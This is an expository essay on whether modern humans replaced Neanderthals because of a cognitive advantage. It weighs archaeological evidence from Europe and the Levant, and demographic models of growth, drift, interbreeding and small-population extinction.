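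Neanderthals also made some things that archaeologists had used to identify modern humans. At two late Neanderthal sites, excavators found lissoirs, specialised bone tools used to smooth hides. At Combe-Grenal in France, about 60,000 years ago, Neanderthals deliberately made bladelets, though these make up only about 5 percent of the stone tools in the layers where they were found. Modern humans later made far more of them. Villa and Roebroeks see this as a difference in how often the two groups made bladelets, not in competence.

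Their explanation is that a small Neanderthal population interbred with growing numbers of modern humans and was gradually absorbed. They compare this with the spread of farming into Europe about 7,500 years ago, when farmers from the Near East displaced many local hunter-gatherers. Nobody attributes this to the farmers being cleverer. In southern Scandinavia, hunter-gatherers kept their way of life for some 1,500 years after farmers had reached central Europe. The parallel is good evidence that one population can largely replace another without a cognitive advantage. But farmers had an obvious practical advantage, because they could feed more people from the same land, and archaeologists cannot point to a comparable advantage for the first modern humans in Europe.

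### Criticism of the review

Thomas Wynn, Karenleigh Overmann and Frederick Coolidge objected in *The false dichotomy* (2015) that scholars who call Neanderthals and modern humans indistinguishable treat any claim of a difference as a claim that Neanderthals were inferior. This objection is sound, because the two populations could have thought differently in ways that affected their survival without one being better overall. They also argued that calling the populations indistinguishable means ignoring the differences between their skulls. This argument is weaker, since nobody has shown that those differences in shape had more than a slight effect on ability.

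Chris Stringer thought that Villa and Roebroeks had been as fair as possible to the Neanderthals but might have missed small differences that mattered. In an interview with Shreeve (2014), in *Gap Between Neanderthals and Us Narrows, But Does Not Close*, he gave the example of eyed needles, which modern humans in Europe had by 35,000 years ago. With a needle, people can sew fitted clothes and make tents from hides, which keep more babies alive in a cold climate. He also pointed to the figurines and flutes of Ice Age Germany. When pressed, he agreed that nobody has found flutes or pictures of animals in Africa from 60,000 years ago, so these examples don't compare people of the same date. He also guessed that Neanderthals had language but used it mostly for practical matters, and seldom asked what would happen if they did something differently. If so, they would have invented less.

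A larger problem is that the review looked mainly at whether both populations had each kind of behaviour, which can't rule out a small cognitive gap. Villa and Roebroeks say that bladelets differ only in frequency, but a small gap could produce that difference, as could larger groups or different needs.

Some of its evidence is also out of date. Villa and Roebroeks treated birch tar as equivalent to the heated stone of southern Africa, but they wrote before experiments showed how easily people can make the tar.

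The review also largely set aside the industries of the changeover, between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago, because archaeologists didn't know who had made most of them. This was prudent, but it left out many of the modern humans who replaced the Neanderthals. Their African predecessors are a fair match for the Neanderthals in date, but may not have had their successors' skills.

### Shared habits in the Levant

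The Levant, the land along the eastern Mediterranean, comes closest to a natural experiment because both populations lived there and made similar tools. Modern humans left burials, pigments and shell ornaments at Skhul and Qafzeh between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago. For roughly the next 20,000 years, the only human fossils identified there are Neanderthal. Villa and Roebroeks quote an earlier suggestion that the Skhul and Qafzeh people "lacked the behavioral capacities" that later helped modern humans compete with Neanderthals. That suggestion relies heavily on a shortage of fossils, and a change of climate could have favoured a population used to the cold. Still, if modern humans already had a large inborn advantage, we would expect them to have stayed.

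Tinshemet Cave in central Israel belongs to the earlier period. Yossi Zaidner and colleagues argue in *Evidence from Tinshemet Cave in Israel suggests behavioural uniformity* (2025) that different human groups in the region had adopted the same way of life. They found the remains of five people in the cave, including two complete skeletons lying on their sides with their legs drawn up, like most of the dead at Skhul and Qafzeh. They also collected more than 7,500 pieces of ochre, some from sources at least 60 kilometres away. One large red lump lay between an adult's legs.

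Zaidner's team compared the cave with Skhul, Qafzeh and Nesher Ramla, an open-air site whose human fossils partly resemble those of Neanderthals. People at all four sites made flakes mostly by one version of the Levallois method and used ochre, and large animals such as wild cattle and horses made up a high proportion of their prey. This combination is much less common at earlier and later sites in the region. The team thinks the combination spread as groups met and interbred.

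The tools, ochre and hunting are fairly good evidence that different populations shared habits. The evidence for shared burial customs is weaker. The team has so far identified the Tinshemet skeletons only as *Homo*, and most researchers regard the Skhul and Qafzeh people as early modern humans. Nesher Ramla, where the people looked most like Neanderthals, has no burials. A Neanderthal woman from Tabun Cave may belong to the same period, but her date is disputed. So the custom could have belonged to modern humans alone, or to people of mixed ancestry.

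Mixed ancestry is a serious possibility. Smithsonian magazine's *A Child’s Skull That Has Long Confounded Archaeologists Might Be a Human-Neanderthal* describes a new analysis of a child who died at Skhul about 140,000 years ago and may have been a hybrid. In Live Science's *140,000-year-old child's skull may have been part modern human, part Neanderthal*, John Hawks replies that only DNA could confirm this, because human skulls vary a lot even without interbreeding. If the region's people were thoroughly mixed, their similar habits would show that the groups could live and learn together, but would be weaker evidence about the abilities of Neanderthals in Europe, who had no such recent mixture.

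Zaidner's team also thinks that these burials were more elaborate than those of the Neanderthals who lived at Amud and Kebara 70,000 to 50,000 years ago. This difference need not reflect a Neanderthal shortcoming, because one population evidently took up these customs at some dates and not at others. Modern humans had reached the Levant by about 180,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found no ochre use there from that time either.

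### Neanderthals and modern humans at Üçağızlı II

Both populations lived in Üçağızlı II, a cave on Türkiye's Mediterranean coast, much closer to the time when modern humans replaced Neanderthals. *Long-term cultural continuity across the Neanderthal–modern human sequence at Üçağızlı II Cave* (Baykara, Turan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neanderthals lived there from 77,000 to 59,000 years ago and modern humans from 59,000 to 47,000 years ago. The tools from both periods are Mousterian. According to Live Science's *Neanderthals and modern humans may have shared culture 59,000 years ago*, both populations got their flint from the same local sources and hunted wild goats, two kinds of deer and wild boar.

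Both also brought in shells of *Columbella rustica*, a sea snail too small to be worth eating. JST's *Evidence suggests cultural exchange between Neanderthals and humans* (2026) counts 29 of them among 59 inedible shells, six with holes. Someone seems to have heated one shell from the Neanderthal period to change its colour, and Smithsonian magazine's *Our Ancestors Loved Shell Trinkets, Just Like Neanderthals* mentions another that someone had polished or worn smooth. Naoki Morimoto, a member of the team, believes both populations pierced the shells to make ornaments, but the team's paper says only that people selected and carried them. İsmail Baykara, who led the work, told Scientific American (*Did our modern human ancestors and Neanderthals share a common culture?*) that the modern humans and Neanderthals "placed high value on potentially symbolic behaviors", but the magazine notes that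 decorative use needs more research. The holes could be natural, as with the Spanish cockles.

The similarities in hunting and toolmaking are the least surprising, because two groups living in the same cave would find the same goats on the hills and the same flint nearby. The similar choice of shells is harder to explain this way, because the beach had many other species. But the excavated area contained only 29 shells from a span of 30,000 years, or about one per thousand years, which is weak evidence of a continuous tradition.

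The fossils are good evidence of who was in the cave, but they can't show who made each object. Hunt's *Prehistoric cave discoveries hint at shared culture between Neanderthals and humans* reports four loose teeth and a piece of jaw with two more. The team identified them from the internal structure of the teeth, which differs between the two populations. JST attributes the remains to two Neanderthals and three modern humans, alongside 19,252 stone tools. If modern humans had left a third of the human remains in the lower layers, two fossils picked at random from those layers would still both be Neanderthals 44 percent of the time (⅔ × ⅔).

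The 30,000 years of occupation also take up only 30 centimetres of deposit, so trampling or a burrowing animal could easily have moved a shell from one population's layer into the other's. But such mixing could hardly have made thousands of tools look alike. If modern humans had arrived with a clearly different toolkit, the excavators should have noticed it in the upper layers. The site therefore gives stronger evidence that modern humans made Mousterian tools than that Neanderthals collected shells.

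Baykara acknowledges that the team can't yet prove direct contact. The newcomers might have learned from Neanderthals, or both populations might have inherited the same regional traditions from earlier groups that had mixed. Archaeologists can't settle this from the tools. At Shukbah Cave in the West Bank, a Neanderthal tooth came from a collection that included a kind of stone point some researchers had treated as evidence of modern humans.

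The modern humans at Üçağızlı II don't seem to have been visibly superior. Ludovic Slimak told Hunt that they appeared to belong to a long-established local Mousterian tradition. In France, by contrast, Slimak (2022) linked different kinds of tools to the two populations at Grotte Mandrin, where the small points were found. Modern humans of about the same date therefore had very different equipment in different places, which is hard to explain by an inborn ability they all shared.

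April Nowell, an archaeologist who wasn't involved in the excavation, draws a more cautious conclusion in Live Science. She says that if the two populations behaved so similarly, whatever separated them may not have left archaeological traces. That is possible, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the archaeological argument for a cognitive advantage and look for evidence elsewhere.

### Klein's late mutation and Mellars's contrast

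Richard Klein can accept nearly all of this and still defend a large inborn gap. He thinks early modern humans behaved much like Neanderthals because their brains were not yet fully modern. In his view, a mutation in Africa around 50,000 years ago then changed how the brain was organised without changing the skull. People who carried it could invent and communicate as we do, and they spread across the world. As Villa and Roebroeks describe his view, the mutation made the expansion out of Africa possible.

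If this hypothesis is right, the Skhul and Qafzeh people should have resembled Neanderthals, and so should most of the Africans in Villa and Roebroeks's comparison. Their review is therefore evidence against the idea that modern humans were always superior, but hardly any evidence against Klein's version. The pattern of migration also fits his hypothesis. *Mapping Interactions of Homo neanderthalensis and Homo sapiens* suggests that modern humans may have reached Greece more than 200,000 years ago, yet the important expansion from Africa came only about 60,000 years ago. Earlier groups left little trace in Europe, while later ones replaced the populations they met. Klein attributes this difference to a change in the brain.

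Paul Mellars put more weight on the European record. For more than 200,000 years, Neanderthals in Europe made flake tools and left only scattered ornaments and markings. Within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival, people were making blades and bladelets in quantity, shaping bone, antler and ivory into standard forms, and wearing beads by the hundred. Mellars thought that so many changes at once, along with the arrival of a new population, needed a common explanation. The strength of his argument comes from the combination of changes. Archaeologists have found earlier Neanderthal examples of many of them, but no Neanderthal site has them all.

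Modern humans also developed new industries faster than Neanderthals did. In western Europe, the Aurignacian, Gravettian, Solutrean and Magdalenian together lasted about 30,000 years, roughly as long as one of the Neanderthal industries above. Wynn and Coolidge's hypothesis about working memory predicts this difference.

Modern humans also moved into cold regions surprisingly soon after their ancestors left Africa. They had reached Ranis in Germany by about 47,000 years ago, when the climate there was much colder than it is today, and Ust'-Ishim in western Siberia by about 45,000 years ago. By 32,000 years ago, people were living on the Yana River, far inside the Arctic Circle, where nobody has found Neanderthal remains. To survive there, they must have had good clothing and shelter and planned for long winters.

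### Dates of the burst

Comparing the two populations at the same dates weakens much of the case that modern humans had a cognitive advantage. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, and the most impressive achievements of modern humans in Europe and northern Asia came at about that time or later.

| Achievement | Approximate age of early examples (years) |
|---|---|
| Tooth pendants at Bacho Kiro, Bulgaria | 46,000–44,000 |
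| Figurines of people and animals in southern Germany | 40,000 |
| Flutes of bird bone and mammoth ivory in southern Germany | 40,000–35,000 |
| Paintings of lions and horses at Chauvet | 36,000 |
| Eyed needles in Europe | 35,000 |
| Settlement on the Yana River | 32,000 |

Of these, only the pendants clearly belong to the time when both populations lived in Europe. Paintings and needles made after Neanderthals were gone can't have helped modern humans replace them, though they may reflect an ability that their makers' ancestors already had. Modern humans did reach Ranis while Neanderthals still lived in Europe, but Neanderthals had already lived farther north in Germany, at Einhornhöhle, and had also occupied southern Siberia. The modern human advance is more remarkable for its speed than for how far north it went at first.

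A more basic difficulty is that modern anatomy is much older than the burst. The earliest known members of our species, at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, lived about 300,000 years ago but didn't yet look fully modern. Villa and Roebroeks date the more modern Omo Kibish skull from Ethiopia to at least 195,000 years ago, and newer work on volcanic ash puts it at 230,000 or more. Our species therefore went nearly 200,000 years after the newer Omo Kibish date, and about 250,000 after Jebel Irhoud, without leaving any figurines, flutes or needles that archaeologists have found.

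If the lack of figurines before 45,000 years ago shows that Neanderthals couldn't make them, it also shows that the modern humans living then couldn't. If those modern humans could make them but had no occasion to, the same could be true of Neanderthals. Peeters and Zwart, like Blessing, object to judging the two populations by different standards. The burst can't by itself mark an inborn difference between them, because most of their shared history came before it.

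### The defenders' reply

Klein replies that the gap he proposes is between people with the late mutation and everyone without it, regardless of their anatomy. This position is consistent, and the late rounding of the braincase gives it a little support.

However, the genetic evidence makes a single late mutation hard to believe. The ancestors of the Khoe-San peoples of southern Africa began to separate from those of other living people well over 100,000 years ago. The Khoe-San have the same capacities as everyone else, so a mutation from 50,000 years ago would have had to reach them through later interbreeding and become almost universal. That could happen if the mutation was extremely useful, but such a rapid spread should have left a clear pattern in the surrounding DNA, and geneticists have no convincing candidate. The simpler explanation is that the shared ancestors of all living people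 already had these capacities. That would mean people had them for tens of thousands of years before the burst, and that an ability can exist that long while leaving very little trace.

The African record doesn't fit a sudden change very well either. The oldest African shell beads and the engravings at Blombos are tens of thousands of years older than the proposed mutation, and some modern humans carried on as before after it. At Sibudu, the plain industry that followed the Howiesons Poort lasted from about 58,000 to 38,000 years ago, a period that includes the mutation's proposed date. Klein could answer that the mutation took time to spread, or that the first beads were too simple to count. Both answers are possible, but together they make it hard to say what evidence would refute him.

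DNA from Üçağızlı II would be a useful test, if any survives in such a warm place. Kyoto University's *A common culture of cave dwellers* (2026) says that the modern humans there may have been close relatives of the founders of all living non-African populations, or survivors of an earlier migration. The second possibility would fit Klein's theory, because survivors of an earlier migration might have left Africa before the mutation. If they were instead close relatives of the founders, then people with essentially our own brains were living much as Neanderthals did. Later people at the neighbouring cave of Üçağızlı I, who made Upper Palaeolithic tools, left large numbers of shell beads, so local customs could have changed dramatically without any change in the brain.

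A smaller cognitive gap is easier to defend, because it doesn't require a mutation 50,000 years ago and allows that Neanderthals and early modern humans did the same kinds of things. Its defenders can point out that modern humans in Africa left far more beads and worked ochre than Neanderthals did at the same dates, and that their descendants eventually produced the burst. A slight average advantage could explain both, but so could larger and better-connected populations, or the much greater number of modern humans who have lived.

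They can also point to the Neanderthals' extinction. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined dated sites with simulations of past climate and found that the two populations used similar habitats and resources in Europe. Competitors that live in the same way in the same places usually can't coexist indefinitely, so some difference between the two populations probably decided which one survived. That difference could have been in ability, but a slightly higher birth rate or steady immigration would also have been enough.

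## How small an advantage could bring about replacement

A small difference in birth or death rates between two populations has little effect in one generation but can have a very large one over several hundred. Whether a slight cognitive advantage could have led to replacement depends on how large a difference in population growth was needed and whether the advantage could have produced it.

### Compounding over generations

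A population's growth factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. If modern humans' growth factor was greater than the Neanderthals' by a fraction *s*, and the two populations started with equal numbers, then after *n* generations:

modern humans per Neanderthal = (1 + *s*)ⁿ

With an advantage of 2 percent, there are 1.02 modern humans per Neanderthal after one generation, 1.2 after ten and about 7 after a hundred. The ratio reaches 1,000 to 1 after 349 generations, or about 8,700 years if a generation lasts 25 years.

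These percentages correspond to ordinary differences in family size. In a population that neither grows nor shrinks, each woman has on average two children who live to adulthood. A 1 percent advantage raises this average to 2.02, or one extra surviving child for every 50 women.

| Advantage per generation | One extra surviving child for every | Years to reach 30 to 1 | Years to reach 1,000 to 1 |
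|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 women | 8,500 | 17,000 |
| 2% | 25 women | 4,300 | 8,700 |
| 5% | 10 women | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| 10% | 5 women | 900 | 1,800 |

The 30 to 1 column may be more realistic, because a population that has shrunk to a few hundred people can die out by chance.

The advantage modern humans needed depends on how long they had to replace Neanderthals. In France and northern Spain, where the two groups overlapped for an estimated 1,400 to 2,900 years, modern humans would have needed an advantage of 6 to 13 percent to outnumber Neanderthals 1,000 to 1. But many of the modern humans in a single region could have been immigrants, so a fast local changeover doesn't prove that they had more surviving children. Across Europe, modern humans had about 7,000 years, from roughly 47,000 to 40,000 years ago, and would have needed an advantage of 2.5 percent to reach 1,000 to 1, or 1.2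 percent to reach 30 to 1.

The time to replacement also depends on the starting numbers. With a 2 percent advantage, modern humans would have taken about 11,600 years to outnumber Neanderthals 1,000 to 1 if they had started out outnumbered ten to one, and about 5,800 years if they had started with a ten-to-one majority.

### Two estimates from death rates

In the best-known estimate of this kind, Ezra Zubrow calculated in 1989 that a mortality difference of about 2 percent could have driven Neanderthals to extinction in about 30 generations, or 1,000 years. That is much faster than in the simple calculation, where a 2 percent advantage over 30 generations gives a ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals of only 1.8 to 1. Reaching 1,000 to 1 in that time would take an advantage of 26 percent per generation.

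The two results differ mainly because Zubrow's 2 percent is a difference in mortality, not in growth per generation. Zubrow worked from life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age, so the extra risk accumulates over a lifetime. If an extra 2 people in 100 die in every five-year stretch of life, about 10 percent fewer reach the age of 25 (0.98⁵ = 0.90). If an extra 2 in 100 die every year, 40 percent fewer do (0.98²⁵ = 0.60). Extra deaths also make a population that is only just replacing itself shrink, rather than grow more slowly than its neighbour. Zubrow's result is therefore a poor guide to what a 2 percent advantage per generation could do.

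Flores (1998), in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, got an even smaller figure, for a different reason. Flores gave both populations the same birth rate and made them compete for the same limited food and land, but gave modern humans a slightly lower death rate. In this model the ratio of Neanderthals to modern humans falls exponentially, and:

extinction time = average lifetime ÷ proportional difference in death rates

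Flores assumed that extinction took 5,000 to 10,000 years and that people lived for 30 to 40 years on average. Under those assumptions, modern humans' death rate would have been only 0.3 to 0.8 percent lower than Neanderthals'.

The flaw is in the definition of extinction time. In that period, the ratio between the two populations changes by a factor of only 2.7. Two populations that started out equal would be at 73 and 27 percent, so the smaller one would not be extinct. A thousandfold change requires either 6.9 times as long or a difference in death rates 6.9 times as large. For that change to happen within Flores's 5,000 to 10,000 years, modern humans' death rate would have had to be about 2 to 5.5 percent lower, which is close to the result of the simple calculation.

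Flores also compared how many blows Neanderthals and modern humans used per stage of toolmaking and found a ratio of 0.995, "curiously close" to the ratio of their death rates. This is surely a coincidence, since nothing connects the two numbers.

### When an advantage grows

The advantage considered so far has been constant, but an advantage in know-how could grow. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added a level of culture for each population to the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe two species competing for the same resources. A larger population can maintain more know-how, which lets it feed more people from the same land. A population that gets ahead in size or know-how therefore tends to get further ahead in both.

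Gilpin and colleagues found in a model that a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population if its cultural lead was big enough. The more Neanderthals there were at the start, the larger the lead had to be. Displacement could happen whether the two populations had the same cognitive capacity or modern humans were better at learning, so the model doesn't show whether the advantage was inborn or came from skills passed down through culture.

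The main difficulty is that the cultural gap would have tended to close if Neanderthals could learn their neighbours' techniques. The shared tools and hunting habits at Tinshemet and Üçağızlı II suggest that such learning was possible in the Levant, though there is much less evidence of it in western Europe. A cultural lead would have been most useful if the skills were hard to pick up from a distance, or if the two populations seldom met on friendly terms.

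Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, simulated how Neanderthals and modern humans spread, competed and interbred across a map with a changing ice-age climate. Rapid swings in temperature and vegetation between 50,000 and 35,000 years ago mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the overall extinction. Timmermann could reproduce a realistic extinction only by making modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

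This is the clearest case among the models for a substantial advantage, because Timmermann compared the simulations with the actual record and didn't just test whether extinction was possible. But an advantage in getting food isn't necessarily cognitive. Archaeology's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020) reports that Timmermann suggested better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems and higher birth rates as explanations. Only hunting has an obvious connection with thinking, and people can inherit good hunting techniques without being cleverer than their neighbours.

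### Replacement by migration and chance

Some researchers have asked whether modern humans needed any advantage at all. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) simulated bands of modern humans in Africa and Neanderthals in Europe. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out, and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes its place. Neither population is better at surviving or spreading. Occasionally, a band from Africa tries to settle in Europe.

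If migration runs only from Africa to Europe, modern humans always replace Neanderthals in the end, even if they have no advantage. New migrants from Africa can re-establish the modern human population in Europe each time it dies out, but Neanderthals have no such source of migrants.

Kolodny and Feldman also let bands migrate both ways. When Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe, and equal numbers of migrants went in each direction, Neanderthals won only about one run in ten. They had an even chance of winning only when each European band was 100 times as likely to send out migrants as each African band. Population size has such a large effect because a migrant band is much more likely to take over a small population by chance than a large one.

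The harder test is whether chance works fast enough. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that the two populations coexisted for 12,000 years, a figure that includes the Levant. Assuming that Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject their model only if a territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. They rejected the model only if fewer than 5 percent of its runs were as quick as the real replacement, so passing this test doesn't make chance a likely explanation.

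Their result also depends on the number of bands. In another version, a band could be replaced only by a copy of one of its neighbours. With 100 bands, each territory changed hands 28 times in a typical run, or once every 430 years over 12,000 years. With 500 bands, it changed hands 694 times, or once every 17 years. The first figure is believable, but the second would mean that bands hardly outlasted a generation. At 50 people per band, 500 bands is a population of 25,000, well within the 5,000 to 70,000 that researchers have proposed for Neanderthals. Chance alone is therefore a reasonable explanation only if the Neanderthal population was near the low end of that range.

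### Testing chance against an advantage

Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, modelled a line of 100 bands, 50 Neanderthal and 50 modern human, with one border between them. When a band at the border died out, its neighbours on either side competed for the empty territory. The researchers varied the chance that modern humans would win this contest.

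The rows for 50 and 55 percent match their results. The other two rows come from the standard random-walk formula, applied to the same set-up.

| Modern humans' chance of winning each contest | Chance that they replace Neanderthals | Average duration, in band lifetimes | Lifetime of a band if replacement took 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no advantage) | 50% | 2,500 | 4 years |
| 51% | 88% | 1,900 | 5 years |
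| 52% | 98% | 1,200 | 8 years |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 500 | 20 years |

A very slight advantage makes replacement almost certain, because modern humans have to win many contests and luck evens out over them. The advantage is a little larger than the win rate suggests, though. If modern humans win 51 contests for every 49 they lose, they win about 4 percent more contests than they lose. If they win 55 for every 45, they win about 22 percent more.

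Shultz and colleagues also argue that chance is too slow. For chance to complete the replacement in 10,000 years, a band could last only about four years, which isn't long enough to raise a child. This is a fair objection to their version of the chance model, but it applies almost as strongly to a small advantage. With a 52 percent chance of winning, a band could still last only eight years. In their model, an advantage small enough to go unnoticed could determine who won, but not within the available time. Part of the problem is that the model has only one border. In Europe, the two populations could have met in many valleys at once, which would have sped up replacement with or without an advantage.

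Their other main argument is that modern humans replaced three populations: archaic Africans, Neanderthals and Denisovans. If modern humans had an even chance of replacing each one, the chance of replacing all three would be 12.5 percent. That isn't especially unlikely, and the three cases may not have been independent, because modern humans may have been more numerous each time. In this model, outnumbering a population 7 to 3 gives a 70 percent chance of replacing it, which would raise the chance of replacing all three to 34 percent.

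Shultz and colleagues suspect that a larger population or one-way migration itself reflects an underlying advantage, since something must explain why one population was larger or why only one could move into the other's land. They may be right, but the explanation could simply be that Africa had more habitable land than ice-age Europe.

The order of events might help to show whether modern humans replaced Neanderthals by chance or because they had an advantage. When only chance is involved, the border moves back and forth, and the eventual losers often push deep into the winners' territory, which they almost never do if the winners have a clear advantage. Neanderthals took over from modern humans at Grotte Mandrin and apparently in the Levant, which counts against a large, permanent advantage for modern humans. However, a change in climate could also have moved the border, and archaeologists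 have no well-established case of Neanderthals retaking a region in the last few thousand years before they disappeared. An advantage that arose late, or that depended on growing numbers, would fit this sequence.

Chance also limits how small a useful advantage can be. As a rule of thumb, luck outweighs an advantage when the advantage multiplied by the population size is about 1 or less. That threshold is an advantage of about 0.1 percent among 1,000 people and about 1 percent among 100. Kolodny and Feldman point out that Neanderthals could therefore have lost even with a slight advantage of their own. Small advantages also take a long time to have an effect. The modern NOVA1 variant's estimated advantage of 0.08 percent per generation would take about 216,000 years to turn equal numbers into a ratio of 1,000 to 1.

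### Dilution by interbreeding

Neanderthals could also have disappeared without dying out, if immigrants kept joining their groups and having children with them. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, assumed that modern humans arrived in repeated small waves from a population so large that it never ran short of migrants. Neither population's genes gave any advantage. If newcomers make up a fraction *m* of the breeding adults in each wave, then after *j* waves:

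Neanderthal share of the gene pool = (1 − *m*)ʲ

Suppose newcomers arrive once a century and make up 5 percent of a group each time. The Neanderthal share falls to 60 percent after 1,000 years and to about 0.5 percent after 10,300. Amadei and colleagues tried intervals of 50 to 150 years between arrivals and found that newcomers would have to make up 0.8 to 8 percent of the group each time for the Neanderthal share to fall to about 0.5 percent within 10,000 to 30,000 years.

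That is longer than the two populations seem to have shared Europe. If one wave arrived per century, newcomers would have had to make up 7 percent of each group every time for absorption to finish in 7,000 years, or 17 percent for it to finish in 2,900. Live Science mentions modelling in which absorption took as little as 10,000 years. Schoenemann and colleagues, who favour absorption, doubt that a small cognitive gap had time to matter. The same objection applies to slow dilution, which takes slightly longer than replacement through a 2 percent growth advantage.

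The more serious problem is that late Neanderthals should have carried a lot of modern human DNA, but the 27 that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied had no recent modern human ancestry. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that a late Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia had only about 2 percent modern human ancestry. They suggest that such people belonged to rare, isolated groups that the immigrants had missed. This could explain one individual, but is much harder to accept for 27 people from a region where modern humans soon took over. Children of mixed couples may have usually grown up in modern human groups, which would explain why recent mixed ancestry turns up in early modern humans but not in late Neanderthals. Interbreeding would then have taken people away from Neanderthal groups without gradually changing the genes of those who remained.

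### Populations too small to last

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, left modern humans out altogether. They gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of recent hunter-gatherers and asked whether small numbers alone could finish them off. Inbreeding alone threatened only groups of about 50. Allee effects, the difficulties that come from having few people around, were more dangerous. In a thinly populated region it is harder to find a partner, and there are fewer people to help with hunting or childcare. Vaesen and colleagues modelled only the effect on births:

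share of women giving birth each year = 0.33 × *N* ÷ (*N* + *A*)

Here *N* is the size of the population and *A* is the strength of the effect. In a population of 1,000, an *A* of 301 reduces the share of women who give birth each year from 33 to 25 percent, which means they give birth every four years instead of every three. All ten simulated populations with these values died out within 10,000 years. Yet a four-year gap is common among living hunter-gatherers, whose average gaps range from 2.3 to 5.4 years.

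People who have children further apart may also lose fewer of them, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds. But it shows how small a difference separates a stable population from a declining one. Scimex's *Did declining fertility wipe out the Neanderthals?* describes a similar study from 2019, in which Anna Degioanni and colleagues modelled lower fertility among young women. A fall of 2.7 percent ended the population within 10,000 years, and a fall of 8 percent ended it within 4,000.

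These models do not easily explain why Neanderthals disappeared when they did. Neanderthals had lived in small numbers for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had died out by chance just after modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans contributed to the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another, without necessarily competing with them for food.

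Currie and Meneganzin (2022) object more broadly, in *Not by demography alone*, that low fertility and small groups themselves need explaining. If Neanderthal women had fewer children because food was scarce, then the cause was whatever made it scarce, such as a colder climate or modern humans hunting the same herds. Birth rates and group sizes describe how a population disappeared, so they can't be an alternative to explanations based on climate or competition. The same goes for explanations based on cognition. If modern humans planned their hunts slightly better, Neanderthals might have had a little less meat, slightly longer gaps between births and, eventually, groups too small to last.

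Currie and Meneganzin are also sceptical of treating chance as the default explanation that others have to disprove. The available dates are too imprecise to rule out either chance or a modest advantage, so this default would favour chance mainly because the evidence is poor.

In a 2021 survey, Vaesen and two colleagues asked specialists to rate possible causes of the extinction from 0 to 6. Small population size averaged 4.44, a social advantage for modern humans 3.19, a technological advantage 2.60 and a cognitive advantage 2.19. Specialists evidently doubt that a cognitive advantage was the main cause, but they disagree with one another, since their ratings for it ranged from 0 to 6. The high rating for small population size is also hard to interpret, because extinction is by definition a fall in population size to zero, and respondents may have been describing the extinction as much as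 explaining it.

### From ability to births and deaths

All these models concern births, deaths and movements, whereas the debate about skulls concerns ability. Schoenemann and colleagues' figure of at most 0.14 SD is a difference in predicted test performance. To use it in a growth calculation, we would need another number:

*s* = cognitive gap in SD × proportional change in surviving children per SD

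Nobody knows the second number for any ice-age population, but we can calculate what it would have to be if a gap of 0.14 SD were the only difference between the two populations.

| Growth advantage needed | Extra surviving children per SD of ability |
|---|---|
| 1.2% (30 to 1 in 7,000 years) | 9% |
| 2.5% (1,000 to 1 in 7,000 years) | 18% |
| 6% (1,000 to 1 in 2,900 years) | 43% |

An increase of 9 percent doesn't seem outlandish for people whose children's lives depended on finding food and keeping warm, but 43 percent would be much harder to believe. These are only impressions, and the true number could even have been negative, because a brain that performs better on some tasks may need more food or take longer to mature. In several industrial countries during the twentieth century, people with higher test scores had slightly fewer children on average. This shows that the connection between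 ability and family size depends on how people live, though it is little evidence about the ice age.

Measuring individuals might also miss most of the effect of a cognitive advantage. If one person in a band of 50 works out how to make warmer clothing, everyone's children benefit, including those of people who could never have thought of it. A comparison of families within the band would show no advantage for the inventor, yet the whole band might grow faster than its neighbours. So a small difference in average ability could matter more between populations than within them. But inventions can also spread to neighbouring bands, which would reduce the advantage.

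The growth calculation doesn't resolve the disagreement between Ogihara and Schoenemann. It shows that a tiny gap could have mattered, as Ogihara argues, but not that there was a gap of 0.14 SD or that a gap of that size had any effect on growth.

Researchers also cannot infer the cognitive gap from the replacement. Even if they knew that modern humans had a growth advantage of exactly 2.5 percent, it could have come from better planning, warmer clothes, resistance to disease or shorter gaps between births. The cognitive gap could even have favoured Neanderthals. If Neanderthals were 0.14 SD more able on average, and each SD led to 9 percent more surviving children, modern humans could have cancelled out that advantage by raising about one extra child for every 40 women, for reasons unrelated to intelligence.
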